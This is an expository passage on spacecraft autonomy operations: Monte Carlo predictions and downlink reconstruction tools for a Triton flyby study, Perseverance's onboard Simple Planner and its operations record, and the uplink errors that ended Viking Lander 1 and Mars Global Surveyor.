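To find out what the planner might do, the team uses a Monte Carlo method, simulating the same goals many times under randomly varied conditions. The team first specifies how much to vary conditions such as how long an activity takes, how likely a camera is to fail, or how many plumes are active. For each run, the program draws a random value for each condition, runs MEXEC in a simulated spacecraft and stores the result. Castano and colleagues designed their system for anything from a handful of runs to hundreds of thousands.

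Nobody can read thousands of predicts one by one, so the software sorts them into clusters according to which goals the spacecraft met and what went wrong. After the flyby, operators find the cluster that best matches the telemetry and compare the real run with that. Invented figures for 10,000 predicts of one flyby show why this helps:

| Cluster | Predicts | Battery charge at the end |
|---|---|---|
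| Full map, no plume | 6,000 | 55 to 65% |
| Plume pictured, map cut short | 3,000 | 38 to 48% |
| Camera reset, map cut short | 700 | 58 to 70% |
| Plume pictured and camera reset | 300 | 40 to 52% |

If the spacecraft finishes its map, reports no plume and ends with 45% charge, that charge looks normal compared with all 10,000 predicted runs, which end with between 38 and 70%. But it is lower than in any of the 6,000 runs in its own cluster, so some part of the spacecraft is probably using more power than the team thinks.

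Sorting by outcome can also hide a fault. If the detector mistakes a cloud of dust for a plume, the spacecraft photographs the dust, cuts its map short and ends with 43% charge. Operators will compare the run with the second cluster, where it looks ordinary in every respect. The comparison can't reveal the mistake, because it happened before the decision that put the run in that cluster.

Vaquero, Rossi and colleagues (2022) concede in *A Knowledge Engineering Framework for Mission Operations of Increasingly Autonomous Spacecraft* that no set of predicts can cover every situation the spacecraft will meet.

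### The autonomy engineer and the downlink tools

Castano and colleagues propose a new job, the autonomy engineer, for someone who understands both ordinary spacecraft operations and the onboard planner. This engineer oversees how everyone's goals are merged into one plan before uplink, and afterwards investigates how the planner behaved. In a 2023 summary of the project, they report that early user studies found the role very helpful.

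The researchers designed two tools for the downlink side. The first is for engineers who look after one part of the spacecraft, such as its power supply. It plots the returned measurements over the matching cluster of predicts and can identify event records that appeared in no predict, as well as predicted ones that never arrived. The second, mainly for the autonomy engineer, shows the goals, the planner's messages about its decisions and, where available, thumbnails of the images those decisions were based on.

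By 2023, JPL had developed these ideas into a Plan Reconstruction tool and a Downlink Inspector. Plan Reconstruction plays back each plan the spacecraft made alongside what the spacecraft then did. To reconstruct the tasks, it needs only event records that MEXEC already produces, so a mission would not have to change its flight software. The Downlink Inspector shows why a task was scheduled when it was by listing the task's priority, the order in which the planner considered tasks, and the times that each kind of constraint left open.

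### What the user study found

Castano and colleagues tested their first designs with six people at JPL. Four came from flight projects: a scientist, an instrument engineer, a mission planner and a data management engineer. The other two, a scientist and the autonomy engineer, belonged to the research team and already knew the scenario. The tools were mock-ups, and a member of the research team operated them at the participants' request.

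Over three days, the participants first learned of a new plume on Triton and had to fit follow-up pictures into a plan that was already full. They instructed the spacecraft to take the pictures only if it detected that the plume was still there. They examined detailed simulations and approved the uplink. On the third day they received the results. The spacecraft had found and photographed the new plume, but it captured only the less important of two older targets because of a camera reset that the researchers had added without warning. The participants had to work out what had happened, and the researchers observed whether they still trusted the software.

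They generally completed their tasks. The most useful findings were about planning. Early, rough predictions indicated that the spacecraft could not observe all three plumes, so the scientists argued over which to give up. A later set of 10,000 simulations put the chance of observing all three at 2%. One scientist complained that a team could spend a month arguing from a false premise. A quick preview can easily miss an outcome this rare, because 20 random runs would include no example of it about two-thirds of the time.

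Probabilities also changed how people negotiated. In an ordinary mission, scientists argue over which observations go into the plan. Here they could include everything and argue over the ranking. One scientist's observation fell from an almost 100% chance of happening to 70% when a colleague added a new one, and the scientist felt that this had compromised it. Some participants also thought it arbitrary to settle such disputes with models of places that nobody knows well.

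On the downlink side, a spacecraft engineer pointed out that looking through the clusters could suggest what the planner had chosen if its own records were late or lost. The autonomy engineer did nearly all the analysis with timelines and short warning messages, and hardly used the task network diagram.

The study suggests that operators can work this way, but it covered only one scenario, did not compare the tools with existing ones and did not count correct and incorrect diagnoses. JPL's *Operations for Autonomy* (2022) reports a larger exercise with eight scientists and operators, two simulated flybys and several faults to investigate. According to JPL, the tools supported the work and helped users gain trust in the software. A stricter test would include some wrong decisions and count how many the operators accepted, because a tool that raises trust in every decision also raises it in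 the wrong ones.

### When the spacecraft reports no plume

Castano and colleagues also worked on filling gaps in the data by inference. In one of their examples, a spacecraft searches for plumes on Triton, reports none, and cannot send all the images it examined. There may have been no plumes, or the detector's threshold may have been too high, or the camera may have been set wrongly.

The method uses a factor graph, a diagram that breaks a large probability calculation into small pieces. Some points in the diagram stand for unknowns, such as whether a plume was active at a given time. Other points, called factors, each describe how a few of those unknowns are related. One factor might describe how often plumes start and stop, another how often the detector misses a real plume, and another the chance that a threshold sent from Earth never took effect. Multiplying the factors gives the relative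 probability of one complete explanation, and the software searches for the explanation that fits the data best.

A small version needs only multiplication. Assume, with invented numbers, that half of the spacecraft's looks at Triton include an active plume. A working detector catches 80% of plumes, one with too high a threshold catches 10%, and a faulty camera reveals none. Before the flyby, the team puts the chances of these three conditions at 95%, 3% and 2%. To keep the sums short, the detector never raises a false alarm. After one look with no report, the possibilities are:

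| Explanation | Calculation | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| No plume | 0.5 | 81% |
| A plume that a working detector missed | 0.5 × 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.095 | 15% |
| A plume, with the threshold too high | 0.5 × 0.03 × 0.9 = 0.0135 | 2% |
| A plume, with a faulty camera | 0.5 × 0.02 × 1 = 0.01 | 2% |

The last column shows each result divided by their total, 0.6185. A working detector stays silent on 60% of looks, one with too high a threshold on 95%, and a faulty camera on all of them. One silent look is therefore weak evidence of a fault, but several silent looks at different places are stronger evidence, provided that any fault lasts through all of them.

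| Silent looks in a row | Everything works | Threshold too high | Faulty camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 95% | 3% | 2% |
| 1 | 92% | 5% | 3% |
| 5 | 63% | 20% | 17% |
| 10 | 13% | 41% | 46% |

After ten observations without an alarm, a fault is much more likely than a working detector, even though no image has reached Earth. The team still can't tell which fault it is, but one more simple measurement could help. Suppose the camera photographs a known star and the star appears at its normal brightness, which happens 98% of the time with a good camera and 10% of the time with a faulty one. Updating the probabilities with these figures gives a 70% chance that the threshold is too high and only an 8% chance that the camera is faulty, so the team should check the threshold first.

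All of this depends on how common plumes are. If only one look in 20 includes a plume, there is still a 93% chance that everything works after ten silent looks. Nobody knows the actual rate yet, and scientists would be sending the spacecraft partly to measure it. The team can try several plausible rates and see whether the conclusion changes. Here it does, so the best use of the next contact window might be to request a few of the rejected images.

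The software also needs a model of how the planner turns goals into actions. Castano and colleagues say that this approach works well for planners with explicit goals but can fail for those that use rules of thumb. For the latter, they suggest rerunning the flight code, which is more accurate but explains less. They do not measure how often the inference found the true cause.

### Building the as-executed record

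Bhamidipati, Rossi and Castano turned part of this work into a quantitative procedure in *Downlink Analysis of Onboard Decisions and Execution Anomalies* (2024). The procedure builds an as-executed record, then scores it against the predictions.

The record has one part for tasks and one for the spacecraft's state. MEXEC logs an event whenever a task moves from one stage to the next. The six stages are idle, command dispatch, command running, wait end, cleanup and complete. In the record, a task starts when its command begins running and ends when the task completes. With the times in between, an operator can see whether a task that finished late also started late or got stuck partway.

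The state part is harder to build because measurements may be sparse or missing. A Kalman filter fills the gaps by combining what a model predicts with what a sensor reports, and giving more weight to whichever is more certain. Take a battery that holds 100 watt-hours (Wh), with an uncertainty of 2 Wh. The model predicts that the next task will use 20 Wh, so the filter expects 80 Wh. The model is imperfect, and the uncertainty has grown to 3 Wh. A reading of 77 Wh then arrives from a sensor with an uncertainty of about 1.7 Wh. The filter compares the squares of the uncertainties:

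weight given to the reading = 3² ÷ (3² + 1.7²) ≈ 0.75

new estimate = 80 + 0.75 × (77 − 80) = 77.75 Wh

The uncertainty falls to about 1.5 Wh. Without the reading, the estimate would have stayed at 80 Wh, and its uncertainty would have kept growing with every task until the next measurement.

The filter takes its predictions from the task network, so it uses the same model as the onboard planner. Engineers therefore don't have to write a second model, which matters because JPL found that operators are slow to adopt tools that need new ones. However, any error in the planner's model also enters the reconstruction. If the model wrongly gives a task's energy use as 20 Wh and no readings arrive, the record will repeat the planner's wrong figure. When readings do arrive, repeated gaps like the 3 Wh above can expose the error.

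### A task that ran and a goal that was met

The record has separate fields for whether a task ran correctly and whether it achieved its purpose. Bhamidipati and colleagues give the example of a spacecraft that is shaking while it takes three pictures. The camera accepts the command, takes the pictures and confirms that it has finished, so the task succeeds. But the pictures are blurred and useless to the scientists, so the overall result is a failure.

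Event records from the executive can establish the first result, but the second requires a person or program to examine the pictures. The scoring method in the 2024 paper uses only the stages of each task and the spacecraft's state, so a run with three blurred pictures scores the same as one with three sharp ones unless the shaking shows up in a state the team tracks. Bhamidipati and colleagues acknowledge that the score does not yet count this difference and leave it for future work.

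### Scoring a run against its predicts

A correct run may do the same things as the prediction but slightly earlier or later. Dynamic time warping, a technique from speech recognition, allows for this by matching two series in order while letting one point in either series match several points in the other. For example, recordings of two people saying the same word at different speeds match well.

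To compare two runs of K time steps, a program fills in a grid D. The entry D(p, q) is the lowest total cost of matching the first p steps of one run with the first q steps of the other. It starts with D(0, 0) = 0 and infinity along the rest of the first row and column. For p and q from 1 to K:

D(p, q) = cost(p, q) + the smallest of D(p−1, q), D(p, q−1) and D(p−1, q−1)

score = 1 − D(K, K) ÷ the largest finite entry in D

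This version corrects the paper's pseudocode, which counts up to the number of tasks or states instead of the number of time steps, and never sets the starting entry to zero, so every entry would stay infinite.

For the state score, the cost is a weighted sum of the differences between the two runs, with each quantity scaled to between 0 and 1. Suppose the predicted battery levels are 0.9, 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5, but the real levels are 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.5 because a task started one step late. A step-by-step comparison gives a difference of 0.4 at the third step. Time warping matches the third real value with the second predicted one, so the total cost is zero and the score is 1.

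If the battery instead stays at 0.9 throughout, the score is 0. But the score is also 0 if the predicted level falls only to 0.89 while the real battery stays at 0.9, because dividing by the largest entry cancels the size of the difference. This effect would be weaker with several noisy states, and dividing by the number of matched pairs would avoid it.

The task score measures how much each task's predicted run overlaps in time with its actual run. The method divides the overlap by the total time that the two runs cover, then subtracts a penalty for any gap between them. The penalty is the length of the gap divided by the whole span, from the start of the earlier run to the end of the later one.

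| When the task really ran | Overlap score | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Minutes 10 to 20 | 1 | 0 |
| Minutes 12 to 22 | 8 ÷ 12 = 0.67 | 0.17 |
| Minutes 30 to 40 | 0 − 10 ÷ 30 = −0.33 | 0.67 |
| Minutes 50 to 60 | 0 − 30 ÷ 50 = −0.60 | 0.80 |

The cost column also corrects the paper. In the paper's text, 1 means a close match, but its pseudocode returns one minus the overlap score, which is 0 for a perfect match and can approach 2. Halving that figure gives a cost from 0 to 1 that is low when the runs agree. This cost needs the full history of a task, and the paper does not explain how it fits into a grid that compares one moment with another.

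The overlap measure also becomes stricter as the number of tasks grows, because the formula treats all the tasks as one box with a side for each task. If one ten-minute task starts and ends a minute late, the overlap is 9 ÷ 11, or 82%. If ten such tasks are each a minute late, the overlap is only 21%. A team would therefore need different pass marks for hours with few tasks and hours with many.

Finally, the method lists the predicts with the highest task scores and those with the highest state scores. For each predict on both lists, it averages the two scores, then reports the highest average. The predict with that average is the closest match, and its conditions may suggest what the spacecraft encountered, such as how many plumes were active. If no predict is on both lists, the formula gives no result, which might be a reason to investigate.

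### The test on 150 predicts

Bhamidipati and colleagues tested the method on a simplified version of the Neptune mission. They began with a one-hour simulated run that had 10 tasks and 5 state timelines. They made 150 predicts from it by adding biases and random noise, then created two more runs to stand in for the real flight, one meant to be in-family and the other out-of-family.

| Simulated flight | Mean task score | Mean state score |
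|---|---|---|
| In-family | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| Out-of-family | 0.0014 | 0.13 |

The gap is wide, but the test was easy because all 150 predicts were variations on a single run. The method was not tested on the problem that prompted the project, an autonomous spacecraft with several very different acceptable outcomes. In the one case where the runs should have matched, the task scores had a standard deviation of 0.21, so some predicts matched much less well than the average.

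Two runs are also too few to show how often the method would raise a false alarm or miss a real fault, and the paper sets no score at which operators should start to worry. The researchers could have estimated the false alarm rate from their existing data by treating each predict in turn as the real flight and scoring it against the other 149. Even if none of the 150 had raised an alarm, the true rate could still have been as high as about 2%. Estimating the rate of missed faults would take many faulty runs, including some with small faults.

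The paper assumes that the simulations adequately represent what the spacecraft might do, so it treats an out-of-family run as an anomaly. But if the spacecraft sees something nobody simulated, such as two plumes merging, and sensibly spends the whole flyby on it, the run will also look out-of-family. Operators would have good reason to investigate, but the score alone would not show that the software had failed.

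A bad decision can also look in-family, because the simulator runs the same planner with the same goals and so repeats its mistakes. In the earlier example with 100 Wh of energy, the scheduler placed A and dropped the more valuable pair, B and C. Every predict with 100 Wh available would do the same, so a real run that lost B and C would match them closely, and the scientists could not tell from the score that their priority order was at fault. The score is better at detecting a spacecraft that behaves differently from its model, such as one with a weakening battery, unless the planner works around the weakness.

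### From prototype to missions

The project's planning tools reached users first. JPL's *Mission Operations Planning for Increasingly Autonomous Spacecraft* (2023) reports that CADRE, a project to send a team of small rovers to the Moon, was using the task network editor for long-term planning. The paper describes a drastic cut in the time needed to write models, but gives no figures.

In its 2023 poster, JPL listed plans to use the reconstruction tools the following year in CADRE's operations on the Moon, a field campaign with a robot called EELS, and an autonomy testbed. Bhamidipati and colleagues intended to build their scores into the Plan Reconstruction tool and to measure how computing time grows with the number of tasks and states. Their test had 10 tasks, while JPL designed Perseverance's scheduler for plans with a few hundred activities.

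## Perseverance's onboard planner in daily use, 2023 to 2026

Perseverance's onboard planner took control of the rover's schedule on 5 October 2023. Since then the rover's team has had to review a real planner's choices, whereas JPL's tools for the Neptune mission had only simulated flights to reconstruct. The planner is the onboard part of a system called Simple Planner, which also includes tools that people on Earth use to write constraints, to test plans and to review what the rover did.

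Parjan and Gaines (2024) write in *In OBP We Trust* that the planner addresses the difficulty every Mars rover mission has had in predicting how much time and power an activity will use. Teams made cautious estimates, so rovers often finished early and sat idle until the next timed command. Moffi, Chien and colleagues (2024) explain in *Simple Planner on Mars2020 General Overview* that the system is "simple" because it does not look for the best possible schedule. Its designers targeted the largest sources of waste and accepted that some waste would remain.

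### One sol, from constraints to telemetry

Connell and colleagues show the same three activities under the old method and the new one. Under the old method, a master sequence started observations with the mast instruments at 11:54, a drive at 13:12, and pictures of the new surroundings at 15:19. Each slot included extra time in case its activity ran long.

Under Simple Planner, the team enters constraints in a planning tool called COCPIT. The mast observations may start any time from 11:30 to 13:30 and should last 53 minutes. The drive must follow them, needs warm wheel motors and can't overlap a relay pass. The pictures must follow the drive. A scientist who needs an exact time can "pin" an activity by shrinking its permitted period to a single moment.

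Some of these constraints are approximations. The tool has to combine the permitted periods of related observations. At first it kept only the time that suited all of them, which Hazelrig and colleagues report "felt draconian", so the teams accepted a looser rule that should work 99% of the time. In the remaining cases, an observation could run at a time its scientist had not wanted, and a reviewer who checked the day only against the combined period would miss this.

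The ground scheduler, Copilot, then makes a trial schedule. If an activity needs heating and has less than 15 minutes of slack, COCPIT adds a helper activity that starts 20 minutes earlier, so that the rover is awake and warm in time. The helper activity is the "shock absorber" from the cliff example, and it uses some energy every time.

Copilot writes the result into a plan file, which replaces the master sequence. The plan file controls when each activity may run. People still write the command sequences that carry out the activities, and the planner can only start or stop them. The team runs the plan file through SSim, a simulator that JPL built from flight software modules, then reviews the output, approves the plan and sends it.

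One onboard program makes the schedules, taking an average of six seconds per cycle in the first year, according to Gaines. A second program, the plan controller, checks about once a second whether to start or stop an activity. It can start an activity early when the rover is idle, or delay one, without waiting for a new schedule. A full scheduling cycle runs every hour, after an activity fails or is mistimed, and whenever a plan activates or the rover wakes.

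The table below sets the fixed times from Connell and colleagues' example beside an invented day under the planner.

| Event | Fixed timetable | Invented day under the planner |
|---|---|---|
| Rover wakes | 11:42 | 11:33 |
| Mast observations | 11:54 to 13:05 | 11:45 to 12:33 |
| Drive | 13:12 to 15:10 | 12:36 to 14:06 |
| Pictures after the drive | 15:19 to 15:53 | 14:10 to 14:35 |
| Optional dust devil movie | Not planned | 14:37 to 14:47 |
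| Rover goes to sleep | 15:59 | 14:50 |

The mast observations end five minutes early, so the controller starts the drive sooner. The drive then ends 20 minutes early, which is enough to trigger a new scheduling cycle. The planner uses the spare time and energy to add a movie that the team had marked as optional. The rover does more than it would have under the timetable and is awake for an hour less.

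The protections that already guarded the rover against human error also apply to the planner. It can't move a relay pass, and its requests to put the rover to sleep go through the same checks as commands from Earth. Other software monitors temperature, power draw and battery charge, and can stop the planner's work if a value goes out of range. At the next pass, the rover sends down a record of what ran and when, along with the planner's forecast for the rest of the schedule.

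### Reading the day back

*Mars 2020 Simple Planner Trusted Autonomy on Mars* (Reich and Chien, 2025) reports between 5 and 55 scheduling cycles a sol. Each cycle builds its schedule one activity at a time. Sending every intermediate step would use too much of the downlink, so the rover sends a file called PlanSummary, a snapshot of the whole schedule that gives the state of each activity and the conditions at the start and end.

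In daily operations, a diagnostic tool called test_gen fills in the missing steps. It reruns the planner's scheduling code on the ground from the starting conditions that the rover recorded. This shows how the code placed each activity and rebuilds the energy and peak power forecasts that the planner was using. If the dust devil movie had not run, an engineer could trace which constraint had ruled it out.

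The SP Dashboard shows how the schedule changed through the day, down to individual activities. It accepts telemetry from both the rover and SSim, so engineers can view the simulated and real days in the same format.

AutoRML retimes the team's plan to produce the as-executed record. Staff reviewing the downlink use the record to see what the rover did, and engineers use it to work out how much power the rover should have drawn. SSim also starts its next simulation from the last known state of the schedule in the record, so an error there can spoil the next plan. For example, if AutoRML marked an unfinished activity as complete, SSim might approve a plan containing another activity that depended on it, which the rover would then not start.

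For about the first six months, an engineer called the OBP chair was responsible for the as-executed record. Waldram describes the chair as the expert on the planner's behaviour, present both when the team reviewed one sol and planned the next. The chair's job was meant to be temporary, and other engineers later took over its duties. It resembled that of the autonomy engineer in JPL's Neptune study.

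### Why SSim is not an exact replay

SSim mainly forecasts upcoming sols, and Connell and colleagues list three ways it differs from the rover.

On Mars, a drive that ends 20 minutes early triggers a new scheduling cycle. Simulated activities have different durations from real ones, so cycles in simulation begin at different times and from different states. Since each cycle can change the schedule, two runs of the same plan can diverge over a sol even if the scheduling code is identical.

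SSim also relies on a predicted battery charge, while the rover's planner gets a new estimate, based on measurements, from other flight software at the start of every cycle. If SSim predicts a charge of 60% at 14:00 but the rover has 66%, the rover's planner may add an optional activity that was not in the simulation.

Heating depends entirely on predictions in SSim, as in the cliff example. Gaines calls heating by far the most complicated part of the planner. Two activities can share a warm-up, for example, and some heaters can run while the rover sleeps but others can't. A forecast a few degrees wrong can therefore change the start time of one activity and the order of later ones.

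SSim can show that a plan is workable under the expected conditions. If an engineer wants to know why the rover made a particular choice, test_gen is the better tool because it starts from what the rover recorded.

In March 2025, Hazelrig and colleagues said the mission was using three different power models and still had not reconciled them. When one model's battery forecast differs from the rover's measurements, an engineer can't tell from the gap alone whether the battery is ageing, an activity drew more power than usual, or the model was wrong.

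Waldram reports that the ground model was too cautious and predicted a lower battery charge than the rover reached. A team that expects the battery to fall close to its limit will stop adding activities. The rover then recharges too early, and the planner keeps the rover's computer on to avoid overcharging the battery, which uses energy that could have gone into science. Waldram suggests reconciling the models, planning for a lower charge and adding more optional activities.

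The last of these works because the ground power model does not count optional activities. Hazelrig and colleagues put this under the heading "Lie", since the team sends activities that its own model may show no energy for and relies on the rover to run them only if it can. They add that these activities usually run.

### Widening the planner's authority

JPL introduced the planner in steps, as it had with EO-1's software. The first steps on Mars were three tests between May and July 2023:

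- In the first, the planner controlled the rover for about 30 minutes. It started dummy activities early and late, cut off some that ran long, and shut down its own plan. Nothing moved.
- The second added relay passes, sleep and heating, again with dummy activities.
- In the third, the planner ran a whole sol of real science and engineering work.

All three tests succeeded, but engineers had written the plans well in advance. The tests showed that the software worked on Mars, but not that the ordinary team could write and check such a plan in a working day. More than 150 staff took a seven-session course in July 2023, and the team rehearsed the daily process from 2 to 14 August. They planned a sol, ran the plan on a full-scale copy of the rover, and used the returned data to plan the next sol. Waldram marks every objective as met except continuing heating during the handover from one plan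 to another, which was a partial success.

When the planner took over in October, it could lengthen or shorten the day's schedule by starting activities early or late, but it could not change their order. The team enforced this by having the ground tools automatically add constraints to the plans, which kept activities in sequence and limited how far each could shift in time. Connell and colleagues say the extra work was worthwhile for building trust.

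Operators found that the planner did what they had asked, and removing these limits became the priority. The second stage let the planner reorder activities, run optional ones and extend drives as long as the battery had enough charge. By May 2024, the operations team was using all the features it wanted. According to Gaines, the planner added nearly 800 metres of driving over the first year, with up to 75 metres on a single drive.

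Waldram lists features that never went into use, including preferred start times and groups of alternatives from which the scheduler runs at most one. Either could have corrected a poor choice in the earlier examples, where a high-priority activity crowded out others. The team decided that the benefits did not justify the work of testing the features and preparing operators to use them. Reviewers therefore have fewer ways to correct an unwanted choice than the software was designed to offer, and must mostly adjust priorities, permitted periods and dependencies.

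The team also wrote down what would make it return to timed sequences:

- Planning took too long. A ten-hour shift was acceptable on the first day, but several single-sol plans in a row at 8 to 8.5 hours would lead to a reassessment.
- SSim had a flaw that left a gap in the checking of commands.
- Too many workarounds built up. The team would multiply the complexity of each by how long it would last, then add up the results for each job and for the whole shift.
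- Heating misbehaved. The note says the team would probably go back if thermal "even so much as looks at us weirdly".

These criteria protected the rover and its operators, but none of them covered a schedule that obeyed every rule and still disappointed the scientists. The team also applied the last criterion much less strictly than it was written. Heating went on to cause more failed activities than anything else, and the team kept using the planner. That decision may have been reasonable, since a heating error that loses one observation is much less serious than one that damages a motor.

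### The anomaly record

By 29 January 2025, the planner had carried out 257 plans covering 429 sols. It had run 6,917 scheduling cycles, about 16 a sol, and completed 7,810 activities that the team had requested.

The team files an anomaly report when something unexpected happens in flight operations. Waldram counts 159 reports for the whole mission between October 2023 and his talk in March 2025, 25 of them about Simple Planner. He cast "a wide net" that included anything new about how the team worked. Moffi and colleagues had counted 19 Simple Planner reports by December 2024, so new ones were still arriving at one or two a month. None led the team to stop using the planner.

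Six of the 25 involved failed activities, and Waldram divides them by cause:

| Cause | Failures | What went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Heating information prepared on the ground | 3.5 | New scripts made errors, and the people checking their output could miss them |
| Flight software | 1.5 | An activity failed to schedule, partly because of the software, and the rover rejected a plan file sent by an unusual route |
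| Ground process | 1 | The team made an error in how it used a ground tool |

The halves presumably represent the activity that failed to schedule, for which the flight software was only partly responsible. On this count, information and procedures from Earth caused three times as many failures as the planner's own code. The planner was applying a flawed policy in most of these cases, so patching the flight software would not have helped. The team instead changed its ground tools to make the heating information more robust.

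Most of the planner-related reports described problems that the team caught on the ground, many when SSim checked a complete set of commands. Reich and Chien count 59 problem reports from 182 test cases run before the rollout, compared with six flight anomalies involving the planner's software.

Six failures against 7,810 completed activities is about one in 1,300. That is a good result, but it counts only outcomes that somebody noticed and judged to be wrong, so it doesn't fully measure the quality of the planner's decisions. A badly chosen priority order, for example, could have lost the team a valuable observation without leading to a report. The figures also come from talks by people who built or operated the system, and they include no matching count for the months before October 2023.

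### Simulating every outcome or only the likeliest

The planner revises its schedule 16 times a sol, so it can carry out the same plan in many ways. Hazelrig and colleagues report that the team simulates the most likely case, sends the plan, and reacts to problems that occur. The team had originally intended to "simulate the multiverse" by running each plan through the ways the sol might go and changing the plan wherever a run ended badly.

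The original idea of running many simulations has merit, because one run is unlikely to reveal an uncommon failure. Suppose cold weather gives a plan a 5% chance of losing a panorama. The most likely run will show the rover taking the panorama, and the team will approve the plan. With 60 runs in randomly varied weather, the team would have a 95% chance of seeing the loss. The warning would be most useful before a weekend, when a three-sol plan may go through about 48 scheduling cycles before anyone can change it.

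Nobody could simulate every outcome of a plan, because 20 activities that can each end early, on time or late already give about 3.5 billion combinations. Random sampling, as in the Monte Carlo predictions for Neptune, would cut the number of runs, but the team would still have to decide what to do about the results. With about six hours to plan a sol, it would have to judge whether to give up something else to avoid a 5% risk to one panorama. If it sends the plan anyway and the panorama fails, it can often request the picture again on the next sol.

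The second approach is practical because each sol has one main purpose and the team does not have time to prepare alternatives. Hazelrig and colleagues note that a team that planned a drive will not return to find that the rover drilled instead. The variations are mostly in timing and order.

Perseverance's hardware further limits the schedules its onboard planner can choose. Most of the cameras work in daylight. Three instruments share the mast and three share the end of the arm, and the mast can't be in use while the arm is placing an instrument. Dependencies between activities and limits on when each may run rule out many other combinations.

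The planner's simplicity also makes it easier to predict. Hazelrig and colleagues say that users expected it to make clever choices about saving energy and were surprised by how "dumb" it was. They trained people to assume that, nine times out of ten, an activity will start as early as its constraints allow. A planner that searched harder for the best schedule might get more done, but a single simulated run would predict its behavior less well.

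The approach also depends on the rover staying safe when the simulation is wrong. If the simulation misses a conflict, the flight software can block two incompatible activities from running together, and fault protection can stop an activity before it causes damage. The team loses time when an observation is lost this way. On a flyby of Triton, the same loss would be permanent, which is why the Neptune study focused so heavily on predicting many outcomes.

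Perseverance's method also depended on experience. Reich and Chien report that JPL dropped formal Monte Carlo tests of the planner because it could use real plans and data from roughly 500 sols on Mars. They add that such tests would have been critical if the planner had been in control from landing. A new mission could not use this method on its first day because its team would not yet know what a likely sol looked like.

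The Perseverance team still runs many simulations when it changes a standing limit. *Tracks Along the Longest Drive on Another World* (Verma, 2026) reports that the team ran thousands before relaxing two driving limits. The rover may now tilt by up to 24 degrees and needs only 20 centimetres of clearance beneath its body. Unlike a daily plan, which expires within a few sols, a tilt limit applies to every later drive, and one set too high could let the rover tip over, which would end its driving.

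### The record to October 2026

The project's later totals show steady use:

| Date | Plans | Sols covered | Requested activities | Distance driven | Rock cores |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 January 2025 | 257 | 429 | 7,810 | 13 km | 4 |
| 25 September 2025 | 384 | 656 | 11,864 | 17.4 km | 8 |
| December 2025 | Over 400 | Over 700 | Over 12,000 | Over 20 km | More than 10 |

The December figures come from the abstract of a talk by Chien scheduled for 7 October 2026. The abstract still lists an average of 16 schedule revisions a day. On 11 October, the rover's total distance since landing reached 45.22 kilometres, which Verma describes as a record for driving on another world.

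One of the cores is Sapphire Canyon, drilled from a rock that may preserve signs of ancient microbial life. The rover collected it on sol 1215, in the middle of a three-sol plan under the planner's control. Scientists chose the rock, so the find provides little evidence about the planner's judgement, but it shows that the team trusted the planner with some of its most important work.

Estimates of the scientific benefit vary with what they count. In an informal analysis of more than 300 sols, Chien found that 96% of optional activities ran successfully, adding about 7.7% to the number of activities. The high success rate also suggests that the ground forecasts were still too cautious and that the team could have asked for more. *First autonomous mission planning system to run on another planet boosted rover's productivity* (Aerospace America, 2026) reports on a paper that uses a broader measure,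 science productivity, and puts the increase at more than 10%. No second rover covered the same ground on a fixed timetable, so any such percentage rests on an estimate of what Perseverance would have done without the planner.

Chien, Francis and Gaines (2026), in *The AI Upgrade Helping Perseverance Work Smarter on Mars*, present the planner as a way to cut wasted time and energy, which can speed up a mission. For example, on sols 942 and 947, soon after the rollout, Perseverance tried and failed to collect a rock core. Each time, the planner switched the rover off instead of keeping it awake for the rest of the time set aside for sampling. Moffi and colleagues put the saving at about 1,000 watt-hours, nearly 40% of the battery's charge. The team could therefore try again on the next sol instead of having to spend it recharging.

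## Sending new plans, software and models through contact windows, 1982 to 2026

To correct a spacecraft's policy, the ground team has to write to the memory of a computer it can reach only by radio. A mistake in one update can leave the spacecraft unable to receive the next. NASA lost two Mars spacecraft after such mistakes, Viking Lander 1 in 1982 and Mars Global Surveyor in 2006.

### Viking Lander 1, November 1982

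By January 1982, after more than five years on Mars, three of the Viking lander's four batteries had lost much of their capacity. *Telecommunications and Data Acquisition Systems Support for the Viking 1975 Mission* (Mudgway, 1983) reports that battery experts then recommended a new charging routine, which would discharge the batteries to a known voltage instead of for a fixed time. On 19 November, a station in Australia sent the commands. The lander was due to transmit during the same session, but no signal came.

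The team assumed that low voltage had tripped a protective switch. On 23 November it sent commands to close the switch and charge the batteries more often. Three days later it found that the new charging data had overwritten the directions for pointing the lander's main antenna at Earth.

The lander needed that antenna to receive commands as well as to transmit. One of its two command receivers had already failed, and the other was permanently connected to the main antenna, so the update had damaged the only route for sending a correction.

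The team did check commands before sending them. The mission had lost the computers that once loaded its commands automatically, so station staff entered each one by hand. A controller then read the commands back, compared their bit patterns with the intended ones and confirmed the transmission times. These checks could catch a typing error, but not a correctly typed command that wrote to the wrong place in memory. To catch that, someone had to compare the command's destination with a map of what the memory already held.

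The lander also had a fallback program, which the team had added in January 1982 in case the last receiver failed. If eight scheduled sessions in a row passed without a command from Earth, which would take about two months, the lander would start transmitting by itself. But it would use the same antenna, with the same overwritten directions.

No one noticed the error for seven days, and four months of recovery work did not correct it. Engineers simulated where the antenna would point if the lander was using battery data as pointing directions, then tried to reach it at favourable times. Three early sets of commands were invalid because the team had left out a required 256-bit idle sequence. Loading each command by hand took two minutes, so engineers automated it with software, and in one stretch in February 1983 they sent 312 commands. The lander never responded, and the project gave up in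 March, although JPL's *Attempts to Communicate to Viking Lander 1 Concluded* (1983) mentions a plan to listen again on 5 May. One NASA history dates the loss to 11 November 1982, eight days before the transmission in Mudgway's log.

### Mars Global Surveyor, 2005 to 2006

The faulty update to Mars Global Surveyor went unnoticed for about five months. NASA's *Mars Global Surveyor (MGS) Spacecraft Loss of Contact* (2007), the preliminary report of an internal review board, traces the fault to the repair of a harmless mismatch.

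The orbiter had two redundant control systems, which were supposed to hold identical settings. In September 2005, the team updated the angle at which the main antenna should point in an emergency, but entered it in the two systems at different times and with slightly different precision. The difference had no practical effect, but it showed up in a later readout of the full memory. In June 2006, the team tried to make the values match but sent the correction to the wrong memory addresses.

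The misplaced data disabled the limits on how far the solar panels could turn. It also corrupted the antenna angle that the orbiter used only in emergencies.

On 2 November, a command to turn the panels away from the Sun drove one of them against its mechanical stop. The orbiter's software flagged the panel as stuck and entered contingency mode, a protective state like safe mode. This left one battery facing the Sun, and it overheated. The power software wrongly classified the heat as overcharging and stopped charging that battery, and the other could not power the whole spacecraft. Both batteries were probably empty within 12 hours. The second damaged setting pointed the antenna away from Earth, so controllers couldn't see or correct the problem.

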